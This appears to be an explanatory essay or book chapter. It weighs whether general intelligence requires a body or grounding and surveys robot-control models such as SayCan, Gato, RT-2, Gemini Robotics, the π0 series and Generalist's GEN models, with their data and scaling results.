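1. The only beings that everyone agrees are intelligent are people and other animals, and they all have bodies.
2. Their concepts grow out of moving, touching and getting hurt, and nothing else could do the same job.
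3. So nothing without a body can be generally intelligent.

A more modest claim is that grounding is necessary and a body is one way to get it:

1. An intelligent system has to connect its symbols with what they stand for.
2. It can't do this using only the relations between the symbols.
3. So it needs a connection to something outside them, which might be a body but might also be a camera or a software environment.

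The most modest claim is about cost:

1. Text and video leave out a lot about how objects behave, and what they do contain can be hard to extract.
2. A system with a body can push an object and measure what happens.
3. So a body makes it cheaper to learn about the physical world, though a system might be able to learn the same things without one.

The consequences for laboratories depend on which version of the argument is true. If intelligence needs a body, language models alone will not reach AGI, however much laboratories spend on them. If it needs only grounding, laboratories can keep their language models and connect them to something that provides it. If a body just saves money, the choice depends on what an hour of robot data costs compared with an hour of video, and robot data is currently scarce and expensive.

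Brooks made the first claim, and his argument for it treats the first two claims as one. He argued that symbols need grounding, but he assumed that only sensors and motors could provide it.

### Dictionaries and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the grounding claim its standard form in "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language with only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more characters. Harnad thought that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that its symbols mean something to the people who use it but not to the computer.

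Harnad's solution required only some words to be connected directly to the world. If a system can pick out horses and stripes with its senses, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise one when it appears. In "The Latent Structure of Dictionaries" (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks of definitions to work out how many words a learner would need to start with. They found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the others, which leaves the problem of how a learner gets that first 1%.

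Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how one of the islanders will reply. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Small talk goes well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

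Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to convey with it. The octopus receives only the expressions, as does a model trained only on text. Bender and Koller argue that a learner can't work out what speakers intend from expressions alone, however much data it has.

They also put the bear question to GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and it gave useless advice. Current models answer such questions sensibly because they were trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks. The octopus had only two people's conversation to learn from, so it was a poor guide to what a text predictor could do. The models' sensible answers don't quite refute the argument about meaning, because the models might be adapting advice that people have written down.

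The Othello experiment in the previous section is a more serious difficulty. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, which are expressions in Bender and Koller's sense, yet its internal activity came to match the state of the board. So a learner can recover a good deal about what expressions describe from the structure of the expressions alone. But it can't tell from that structure which thing is being described. Othello-GPT would have learned the same patterns from another game whose moves followed the same rules. If that is all that text leaves out, a few connections to things outside the text might settle it, much as 1% of a dictionary is enough to define the rest.

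Bender and Koller conceded that some text contains more than expressions. Programmers often store tests next to their code, which give an input and the expected output. They wrote that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding and could conceivably learn what the code means. Laboratories have since gone well beyond this by letting models run code and training them on the results.

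### Colour without sight, and pictures without touch

People born blind are the nearest human case to a system that learns about the world from descriptions. In "Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults" (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people about the colours of objects. Blind people were less likely to name the usual colour of a familiar thing, but they agreed with sighted people about how colour works. For example, they expected two pieces of the same kind of fruit to be the same colour and two cars to be different colours. Both groups also made similar judgements about invented objects from an imaginary island and gave similar explanations, so the blind people weren't just repeating facts they had heard.

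Models that learn from text pick up some of the same structure. In "Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?" (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared how these models represent colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people, and the two partly matched.

Neither result shows that description is enough on its own. Blind people have never seen red, but they have handled fruit and sat in cars, so they can attach what they hear about colour to objects they already know. A text-only model has no such experience to build on. But the evidence from blind people does count against one version of the necessity claim, that each concept needs its own sensory experience.

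According to Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, Harnad argued in 2024 that training a model on pictures as well as words doesn't supply what text lacks. It only replaces the Chinese dictionary with one that translates Chinese into images, which the model again stores as statistics. But the pixels in a photograph of a cup are there because light came from a cup, which isn't true of the word "cup". The optic nerve also delivers coded signals, so if coding were enough to break the connection, our eyes couldn't ground anything either. A better objection to relying on images is that a photograph doesn't react, so you can't push the cup in it to find out whether it would tip over.

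Software reacts to a model's actions. If a model deletes a file, the next program that needs the file will fail, and the model can observe the failure. This connects words such as "file" and "delete" to consequences, though it's not obvious that it does so for "cup".

### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

The argument resumed as laboratories added images, sound and tools to their language models. In "AGI Is Not Multimodal", an essay in The Gradient in June 2025, Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argued that combining separate kinds of data would not produce AGI. He thought researchers should start with a system that acts in an environment and let its handling of images and words develop from that. Spiegel requires an AGI to solve physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot, so part of his conclusion follows from his definition. His point about Othello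 does not depend on that definition. A model that can reconstruct the state of an Othello game, which fits in 64 squares, may still be unable to represent a knot.

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) think that creating works such as symphonies and complex scientific theories requires language, invention, complex inference, self-awareness and embodiment. Of these, they think chatbots lack only embodiment and, apparently, self-awareness. A year later, systems without bodies were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A proof is not a theory of physics, but it is similar enough to make the need for embodiment look doubtful.

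Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. From five published definitions of intelligence, they extract four requirements: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Prediction, they say, doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text very well without it, but the other three do. Motivation requires a system to rank some situations above others, and the ranking has to come from outside the symbols. To understand causes, the system has to act and observe what changes. To learn from experience, it needs both the ranking and the feedback from acting. They argue that none of this requires a body.

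One objection is that a system might understand causes in software and still not understand why a stack of plates falls over. Ma and Narayanan answer that intelligence does not require physical intuition, and that a system could in theory get it from images and sound anyway. But they concede that bodily experience "may be the only tractable way to model physical intuition". Anyone who thinks general intelligence includes physical intuition could therefore accept most of their argument and still advise laboratories to build robots.

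The contrary view comes from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers held in August 2025. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They reason that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that our own complex behaviour clearly shares an evolutionary continuity with that of animals such as chimpanzees. But the agreed examples are also all made of living cells, and few people conclude that an intelligent machine must be. The examples show that intelligence can arise in something with a body, but they don't show that a body is necessary.

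The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because they define "embodiment" differently. Ma and Narayanan define it as presence in the physical world. Fellous and colleagues include simulated systems that have something like a body and interact with the physics of their world, so a simulated robot is embodied only under the second definition. The papers' real disagreement is about agents that work only with files, websites and code.

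Fellous and colleagues also suggest that embodiment may be what separates actual general intelligence from the simulated kind that language models may already show. That makes their hypothesis difficult to test, because a defender could call the intelligence of a system without a body simulated even if it passed every test anyone could think of.

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists embodiment as one of 23 requirements for general intelligence but judges that the strong claim, that intelligence needs a body, goes beyond the available evidence. Some of that evidence comes from patients who still reason logically but make poor decisions after losing access to signals from their bodies. These cases show that people use such signals to make decisions, but a machine might use something else.

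Bakshi defends a moderate position instead, that embodied grounding provides "cognitive structures not achievable through linguistic training alone". Laboratories could accept this and carry on much as they are, since none of the leading ones now trains on language alone. Bakshi is more critical of robots built on language models, which he says invert normal development. A child handles objects first and learns the words for them later, whereas these robots get their concepts from the web and a body afterwards. Experiments with such robots can help to settle whether the order matters, and Google DeepMind published some in 2023.

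### The claim that survives

The claim about cost has held up best. Even Ma and Narayanan accept it, and none of the results from mathematics or programming counts against it. The necessity claim has held up much less well. Its defenders can still say that proving theorems isn't general intelligence, but they need to name a cognitive task that a system without a body will never manage, and such systems can now do several of the tasks once proposed.

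The grounding claim may well be true, but it is hard to test on current models. They have all been trained with images, the results of running code or people's ratings of their answers, so anything they achieve is compatible with grounding being necessary. Laboratories have little reason to pay for the experiment that could refute the claim. It would involve training a model on text alone, with no feedback of any kind, and showing that it could master an unfamiliar environment as well as a model given both text and feedback.

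An experiment to refute the claim about cost would be easier to design. Researchers could take two copies of one model, train the first on robot data, and spend the same amount training the second on video, text and software tasks. Both would then get the same short practice on physical tasks new to both. If the second copy regularly did as well as the first, a body would not have reduced the cost of training. The tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots are relevant, but they did not include a matched comparison.

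Researchers could also test the same two copies on tasks unrelated to robots, such as planning a project or proving a theorem in geometry. If AGI is defined by cognitive tasks alone, the embodied route is worth its extra cost only if the copy trained on robot data does better on these tasks too.

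## Google DeepMind builds robot control on top of language models

For most of the 2010s Google had two large AI research groups. Google Brain, which began in California in 2011, worked mainly on language and vision, and some of its members helped invent the transformer. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, became famous for programs that played Go and video games. In 2022 researchers in each group applied the methods behind language models to robots, in nearly opposite ways.

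### SayCan: choosing among skills a robot already has

A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, avoided this by having the model choose from a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table". Most of the team worked for Robotics at Google, and the rest for Everyday Robots, the sister company that made their robot. The team trained networks to carry out the skills, and used reinforcement learning to train another network that estimates from the camera image how likely each skill is to succeed.

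Their system, SayCan, gives every skill a score:

score = p(description | instruction) × p(success | situation)

The first factor is the probability that a language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step in a reply to the instruction. Ahn and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. The second factor is the estimated chance that the skill would work in the robot's current situation. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, SayCan adds the skill's description to the reply, and the scoring repeats until "done" scores highest.

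Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while no sponge is in view. With made-up numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

If the robot followed the language model alone, it would try to grab a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying the two numbers gives a higher score to finding a sponge first. Once the robot has found one, the two numbers for "pick up the sponge" might rise to 0.80 and 0.85, for a score of 0.68, and that would become the next step.

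The rule assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress, and that the language model's probability for a skill is the chance that it helps if it succeeds. The second assumption is rough, because PaLM's probability measures how likely the words describing the skill are to come next, which is only a stand-in for whether the action would help.

SayCan still worked fairly well. Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen. SayCan chose a suitable series of skills for 84% of them, and the robot completed 74%. Without the estimates of success, only 67% of the plans were suitable, so the estimates halved the number of unsuitable plans. They mattered most for instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, where leaving them out cut the share of suitable plans from 64% to 18%. In a real kitchen, SayCan chose suitable plans for 81% of the instructions,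 but the robot completed only 60%.

The researchers also replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller Google model, and kept the same robot and skills. Suitable plans fell to 70% and completed instructions to 61%. A robotics group could therefore improve its robot by waiting for a better language model, without recording more movements. But SayCan used the language model only to choose skills, so what PaLM had learned from text could not improve the robot's grip on the sponge.

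### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained Gato, a single transformer with about 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They turned words, patches of images, button presses and the forces at a robot's joints into tokens, and trained Gato to predict the next word or action. Most of the game and robot data came from programs that each specialised in one task or a few, and Gato learned to imitate them. Text and images made up about 15% of the training mix.

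Gato reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 tasks. One set of weights can therefore hold hundreds of skills, but learning one skill doesn't necessarily improve another, and training on other tasks may have lowered Gato's Atari scores. Gato matched the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues thought a bigger Gato might close the gap. They had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

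DeepMind's researchers tested transfer directly by holding back four tasks from pretraining. They pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different kinds of data, then fine-tuned each on a limited number of demonstrations of a held-back task. Pretraining on all the kinds of data worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly task. Pretraining on text and images alone made no difference on the pole task and worsened performance on the assembly task. It helped with finding apples in a simulated 3D world, perhaps because the scenes looked a little like photographs. On Atari boxing, the network with no pretraining seemed to do best.

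Gato's results on a real robot arm look more impressive, but they may not show any benefit from training on Atari or text. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on those demonstrations. Gato's training data already included about 15,000 successful attempts by a real arm to stack red on blue, and many more in simulation, so this data alone could explain the improvement.

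Gato therefore provided little evidence for the language route, although it was a small model trained on relatively little text. DeepMind's next system of this kind controlled only robot arms. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a model trained in much the same way as Gato, but on 253 robot-arm tasks, with each version generating extra training data for the next.

### RT-2: robot movements written as text

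RT-2 kept Gato's idea of a single network that outputs movements, but started from a model that had already learned from the web. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, introduced the term vision-language-action model, or VLA, for this kind of system. They built it in four steps:

1. Take a pretrained vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. They used two from Google, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, in versions with between 5 and 55 billion weights.
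2. Write the robot's movements as tokens. Each command has eight numbers: one says whether to stop, three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation and one sets how far the gripper opens. Apart from the stop signal, each number is one of 256 levels, so a command might read "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".
3. Train the model on web data and robot data together. The web data included captions and questions about pictures. The robot data came from 13 robots that had spent 17 months in an office kitchen, with a written instruction for each recording. Robot data made up between half and two thirds of the mix, and the objective was still next-token prediction.
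4. Run the model as a policy that may output only valid action tokens. Software converts these into a movement, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats. The largest version ran on Google's servers and managed one to three commands a second.

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. On tasks from the training data, RT-2 did no better than RT-1, their earlier robot model, and both succeeded more than 90% of the time. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time on average and RT-1 32%. The gap was wider for commands that required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving a drinks can to a picture of Taylor Swift. The largest RT-2 succeeded on 60% of these and RT-1 on 17%.

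These comparisons don't show that web pretraining made the difference, because RT-1 had only 35 million weights and a different design. Brohan and colleagues ran a better test that kept the network fixed. The version with five billion weights averaged 9% in unfamiliar situations when trained from random weights on robot data alone, and 42% when it had first learned from the web. Continuing to train on web data alongside the robot data added another two points, and eleven points in the largest version, probably because it kept the model from forgetting what it had learned.

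The jump from 9% to 42% is the clearest evidence that what a model learns from the web can transfer to a robot. The practical benefit is smaller than that jump suggests, because RT-1 scored 32% without any vision-language pretraining. Part of the reason for the 9% score was that a very large network is hard to train on recordings from 13 robots. The pretraining combined pictures with text, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The result supports the language route as laboratories now practise it, with images included.

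RT-2 gained knowledge of objects and words from the web, but Brohan and colleagues write that it learned no new motions from it. They list wiping with a towel, folding a towel and using tools among the tasks it did badly. In one test it found the right pen and pushed it, and the pen rolled off the table.

Bakshi objects that such robots get their concepts first and a body afterwards. That order evidently works for recognising objects and interpreting instructions. Nobody trained RT-2 in the reverse order, so it remains possible that a model that learned to handle objects first would move better. Several RT-2 researchers later co-founded the company Physical Intelligence, whose π0 model also starts from a vision-language model.

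### Brain and DeepMind become one organisation

Google DeepMind introduced RT-2 in July 2023, three months after it was formed. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had announced in April that Brain and DeepMind would merge under Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief executive. Pichai said that one team backed by Google's computing power would make faster progress, and that its first big project would be a series of models that could handle several kinds of data.

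Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time, Google was paying for two families of language models, Brain's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Robotics had little to do with the merger and, if anything, was shrinking. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had closed Everyday Robots as a separate business early that year and moved some of its staff into Google's research division.

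The merged group's first shared model, Gemini, came out in December 2023. Google trained it from the start on text, images, audio and video, so researchers who had previously started from separate models could use the same one. In 2024 Pichai moved more of the company's model-building teams into Google DeepMind.

### Gemini Robotics

Carolina Parada, who leads Google DeepMind's robotics work and co-wrote the SayCan paper, announced the first robot models built on Gemini, based on Gemini 2.0, in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025). Six months later, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) described a version whose action model generates written reasoning before it moves and can apply what it learned on one robot to another.

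The system still has two main parts. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), published in July, describes a VLA that controls the robot's movements and a second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning"), that makes the plans. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the planning model takes in live video, talks to people and calls the VLA as a tool, much as a chatbot might call a search engine. Developers can give it other tools instead, such as the navigation software of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot.

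This is SayCan's division of labour with two changes. The low-level controller now benefits from web pretraining too, as RT-2 did. The planner also monitors whether each step has worked, whereas SayCan had no direct way to detect that a skill had failed. Monitoring is still difficult. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 finds the moment when something happens, such as a cup becoming full, with 91% accuracy. It was right 57% of the time when it had to place a video frame in one of five stages of a task, compared with 20% for random guessing.

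Earlier versions of Gemini Robotics controlled only a humanoid's upper body, but Gemini Robotics 2 can control all of it. In one demonstration, Apollo 2, a robot made by the American company Apptronik, walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it on a low shelf. Parada concedes that the robots need to move faster, and *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) noted that their dexterity still lagged. A smaller version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples.

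In November 2026 Google DeepMind released another action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable so far. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported results from more than 200 tasks in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The new model swept rubbish into a dustpan with a brush in 52% of attempts and folded trousers in 40%, while an earlier model scored 0% on both. RT-2 could not do such tasks. In a trial on a Mercedes-Benz production line, Apollo 2 sorted car parts into trays with a success rate of 96%. That is good for a robot with a few weeks of extra training on the job, but it would still need a person nearby because it makes a mistake in every 25 attempts.

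These figures measure progress from one robot model to the next, but not how much of it came from Gemini and how much from better robot data. For RT-2, the comparison with five billion weights began to separate those two effects.

智东西 also describes a less direct contribution from language models. Google DeepMind used its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of variations for the robot to practise in. It also used the model to analyse videos of failed attempts and suggest causes and fixes, which were then tested in simulation and on real robots. People who argue for the language route expect language models to help with robotics, and this is a small example of that help. People still had to supply real demonstrations, and Google DeepMind kept a specialised action model, whereas GPT-6 Astra has controlled robots without one.

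### What stayed separate

Google DeepMind's robotics work still depends on its own data and has its own measure of progress, the share of physical tasks a robot completes. It also has its own staff, and Parada credits well over a hundred people by name for Gemini Robotics 2.

Genie is further from the language models. It is a world model that predicts how a scene will change in response to an action. The first version, published in 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of video of platform games. The videos didn't include the players' button presses, so the researchers trained one part of the system to represent the change between two frames as one of eight codes. They trained another part to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and a code. A person could then choose codes to play in a world that Genie generated frame by frame. Genie 3, released in August 2025, can turn a written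 description into a scene that a person explores for a few minutes.

The scientific models are even more specialised. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from structures that biologists had measured in laboratories, and they judge it by how closely its predictions match such measurements. Even a model that was very good at predicting web text would not obviously replace those measurements. Hassabis and a colleague, John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

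In mathematics, by contrast, Google DeepMind moved from specialised systems to Gemini, its shared language model. In 2024 two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Research on game-playing also moved towards the shared model. SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games, runs on Gemini, and Google DeepMind has tested it in worlds made by Genie, a video model.

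Of the four levels of consolidation, the trained model has changed most. The goal and the architecture were already shared, since DeepMind had aimed at AGI from its founding and both PaLM and Gato were transformers. SayCan and Gato had no weights in common in 2022, but by late 2025 the robots, the game agent and the Olympiad system all drew on Gemini. The teams consolidated less than the merger suggests, because Google DeepMind put specialised groups under one management without dissolving them. The groups that adopted Gemini work on problems that people can largely state in words or pictures, while AlphaFold and Genie need outputs of a different kind.

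The sharing has also been shown mainly in one direction. Brohan and colleagues tested whether web data made RT-2 better at controlling robots. They did not test whether robot data improved its reasoning, which is the result someone who thinks AGI needs a body would want.

### Why Hassabis keeps several lines of work

Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that about half of the organisation's effort went into scaling and half into new ideas, and that he expected AGI to need both. He said language models had learned more about the world than he had expected. But much about space and movement is hard to describe, so people seldom write it down, and he thought world models could help to fill that gap. His reason for the scientific work is different. He has always wanted to use AI to make discoveries, and AlphaFold is valuable even if it brings AGI no closer.

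Hassabis's argument about space and movement resembles the claim that having a body makes it easier to learn about the physical world, but he doesn't say a body is necessary. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he would once have expected a system to have to act in the world to understand everyday physics, but that Veo 3, Google's video generator, had surprised him by learning so much of it from watching. If models can learn physics this way, laboratories may need fewer robots than the embodied route suggests, although video, like photographs, doesn't record the force of a grip.

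Google has enough income to back several approaches at once, but Hassabis said in April 2025 that the company would eventually combine Gemini with Veo to improve Gemini's understanding of the physical world. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's website still listed Veo, Genie and Gemini Robotics as specialised models, separate from Gemini.

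## Physical Intelligence and the attempt to scale robot data

Text and video don't record how hard a hand grips or the motor commands a robot would need to grip that hard. So some researchers who are happy to use language models still think robots must gather a lot of their own data.

The best-known company attempting this is Physical Intelligence, which several of the RT-2 researchers co-founded in San Francisco in 2024. There is no large existing store of robot data as there is of text, so the company pays people to record some. It wants to use this data to build one model that can control any robot. Other former Google researchers started Generalist, which has a similar aim but relies much less on models trained on the web.

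### How π0 turns noise into movement

Physical Intelligence released its first model, π0, in October 2024 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). The company started with PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion weights that Google had trained on web data, and added a network of 300 million weights, called the action expert, which uses PaliGemma's internal activity to produce movements. It trained the combined model on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, covering 68 tasks and seven types of robot, and on public recordings from other groups.

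π0 produces the next 50 commands together, and can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second, compared with at most three for RT-2. It does this by flow matching, a method related to the one behind many image generators. The model starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a usable movement.

During training, the software takes a demonstrated movement A and a list of random numbers ε of the same length, and mixes them:

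A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ runs from 0, which gives pure noise, to 1, which gives the demonstration. The network v receives the mixture A_τ and the robot's observations o, and predicts the direction from the noise to the demonstration. Training lowers the average of this penalty:

‖v(A_τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The penalty is the squared distance between the predicted direction and the correct one. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their procedure for generating movements only works with the opposite sign.)

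Suppose a movement is a single number, with 0.8 as the demonstration and −0.4 as the noise. The correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. When the robot is working, the model takes ten steps, each a tenth of the predicted direction, so a perfect prediction would move the number from −0.4 to 0.8 in steps of 0.12.

The noise is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. If half the demonstrators reach around the left of a cup and half around the right, a network trained to output one best guess may average the two paths and hit the cup. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left path and others to the right.

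π0's observations consist of two or three camera images, the instruction and the angles of the robot's joints. They include no measurements of force or touch. The joint angles contain some indirect evidence of contact, since a gripper that stops before it has fully closed is probably holding something. But the first large robot dataset of this kind left out much of the information that is supposed to make robot data necessary.

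After further training on particular tasks, π0 could take crumpled clothes out of a bin and fold them. Black and colleagues also trained a version without a vision-language model, and it was much worse at following instructions. That version had only 470 million weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of web training from the benefit of size.

### Which data helped π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

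Most robot models had been tested in rooms much like those in their training data. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested the next model, *π0.5*, on wheeled robots with two arms in three homes that were not in its training data. They told the robots to put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket or items in a drawer. Each task took about two to five minutes. The robots did these tasks fairly consistently in all three homes, but they still made odd mistakes, such as opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away.

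Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots doing housework, recorded in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other robots and captioned pictures from the web. To find out what each source contributed, the researchers trained versions without it and had them move named objects into a drawer or sink. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own summary of the work, gives these success rates:

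| Training data | Familiar types of object | Unfamiliar types of object |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| No data from stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, so the two sets were probably not equally difficult, and it is safer to compare numbers within a column. Web data made almost no difference for familiar types of object but added 20 points for unfamiliar ones, which fits the RT-2 result. Data from other robots made a bigger difference than web data in both columns.

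In this test, the researchers kept the 400 hours of housework data but varied the number of homes it came from. Performance generally improved as the number of homes rose from 3 to 104. With 104 homes, the model did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes. But that result depended on the other data sources. A model trained only on wheeled-robot data did much worse, even when that data came from the test homes.

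π0.5 first writes down the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movement. Black and colleagues tried having GPT-4 choose the steps instead, and this worked worst of all the methods they compared. π0.5's own choices led to better results than those of a human expert. GPT-4 was already two years old, so this may not hold for newer language models. But it does suggest that choosing steps for a robot requires some knowledge of what that robot can do, which SayCan had to supply separately.

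### π0.7 and the use of bad data

Robot demonstrations vary in quality, and a model that imitates all of them will also imitate the clumsy ones. Researchers usually throw the worst recordings away. For its newest named model, from April 2026, the company kept them and labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from one to five, and any mistakes (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). When the robot is working, the researchers ask the model for high speed, a quality of five and no mistakes. A separate model can also generate a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

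To test the labels, Physical Intelligence trained eight models on laundry data, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the recordings, with and without labels. Adding worse recordings could degrade the models trained without labels, but those trained with labels kept improving. A company can therefore train models on recordings it would once have deleted, including failed attempts by its earlier models.

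π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had folded shirts with smaller robots but never with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model did not just copy the movements of the smaller robots. It gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the bigger arms better, whereas the people in the training data had tilted the gripper.

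On unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot, π0.7 typically succeeds 60% to 80% of the time, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones. A person can talk it through a longer job, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, and the company can then use those spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the steps. Ai and colleagues admit it is hard to tell which tasks are really new. They had not recorded the air-fryer task, but similar appliances appeared in their videos of people and in data from other groups.

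### Generalist's scaling law

Physical Intelligence's experiments show that more varied data helps, but they don't provide a formula for how much. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* offered one:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

This has the same form as the law Kaplan and colleagues found for text. D is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to a particular group of tasks. L is the error in predicting the next action after further training on those tasks. Generalist tested 16 groups of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food, and the error fell in all of them as pretraining data grew. Models with one billion weights stopped improving early, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

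The benefit of more data depends heavily on α. Ten times more data would cut the error by 11% if α were 0.05, and by half if it were 0.3. The text of Generalist's announcement gives the formula without a value for α, so it is better evidence that progress is predictable than that it is fast.

The law also predicts how closely a model matches recorded actions, not whether a robot finishes the job. A robot can move differently from a person and still pack the box, or match the person almost perfectly and drop the box at the end. When Generalist tested its models on real robots, those with more pretraining succeeded more often, which makes the law more convincing, though it still doesn't predict success rates.

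Later results suggest that the pretraining helped a lot. In April 2026, Generalist reported that robots serviced vacuum cleaners, folded boxes and did similar jobs with an average success rate of 19% without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with its new model, GEN-1. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. The improvement from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining because the model design stayed the same. The improvement from 64% to 99% came from more data, better algorithms and reinforcement learning together, so it is weaker evidence for the value of more data.

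GEN-1.5 followed in August. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes in-context learning like GPT-3's, except that the model is shown a recorded movement instead of written examples. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights, the model succeeded 59% of the time on ten tasks such as opening a jar, though the company had not trained it to learn this way. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task raised the success rate to 83%. The tasks were short and simple, but GPT-3's first results were also uneven.

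Some roboticists doubt that scale will be enough for longer jobs. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that small errors build up over a long task and that current policies have no reliable way to diagnose a failure and recover. It proposes a system that also plans, checks results and changes its plan. GEN-1 can recover from some accidents, such as knocking a washer out of its grip, so it would be too strong to say that policies can't recover at all, but the objection is harder to dismiss for a robot left alone in a house all day.

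### How large is the data gap?

A popular way to compare text with robot data is to convert both into time. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per English token. People read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. At that speed, reading all of Llama 3's data would take about 47 billion minutes, or 90,000 years without a break. GEN-0's 270,000 hours of robot data come to 31 years, so the text is about 2,900 times as long.

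Both sides have grown since then. GEN-1 used half a million hours, and Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of language models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens:

| Training data | Amount | Time without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion tokens | 90,000 years |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion tokens | 216,000 years |
| π0 | 10,000 hours | 1.1 years |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 hours | 31 years |
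| GEN-1 | 500,000 hours | 57 years |

The ratio between Qwen3 and GEN-1 is about 3,800, so on this measure the gap has widened. The figure for Qwen3 is rougher because its data includes many languages, code and text generated by other models.

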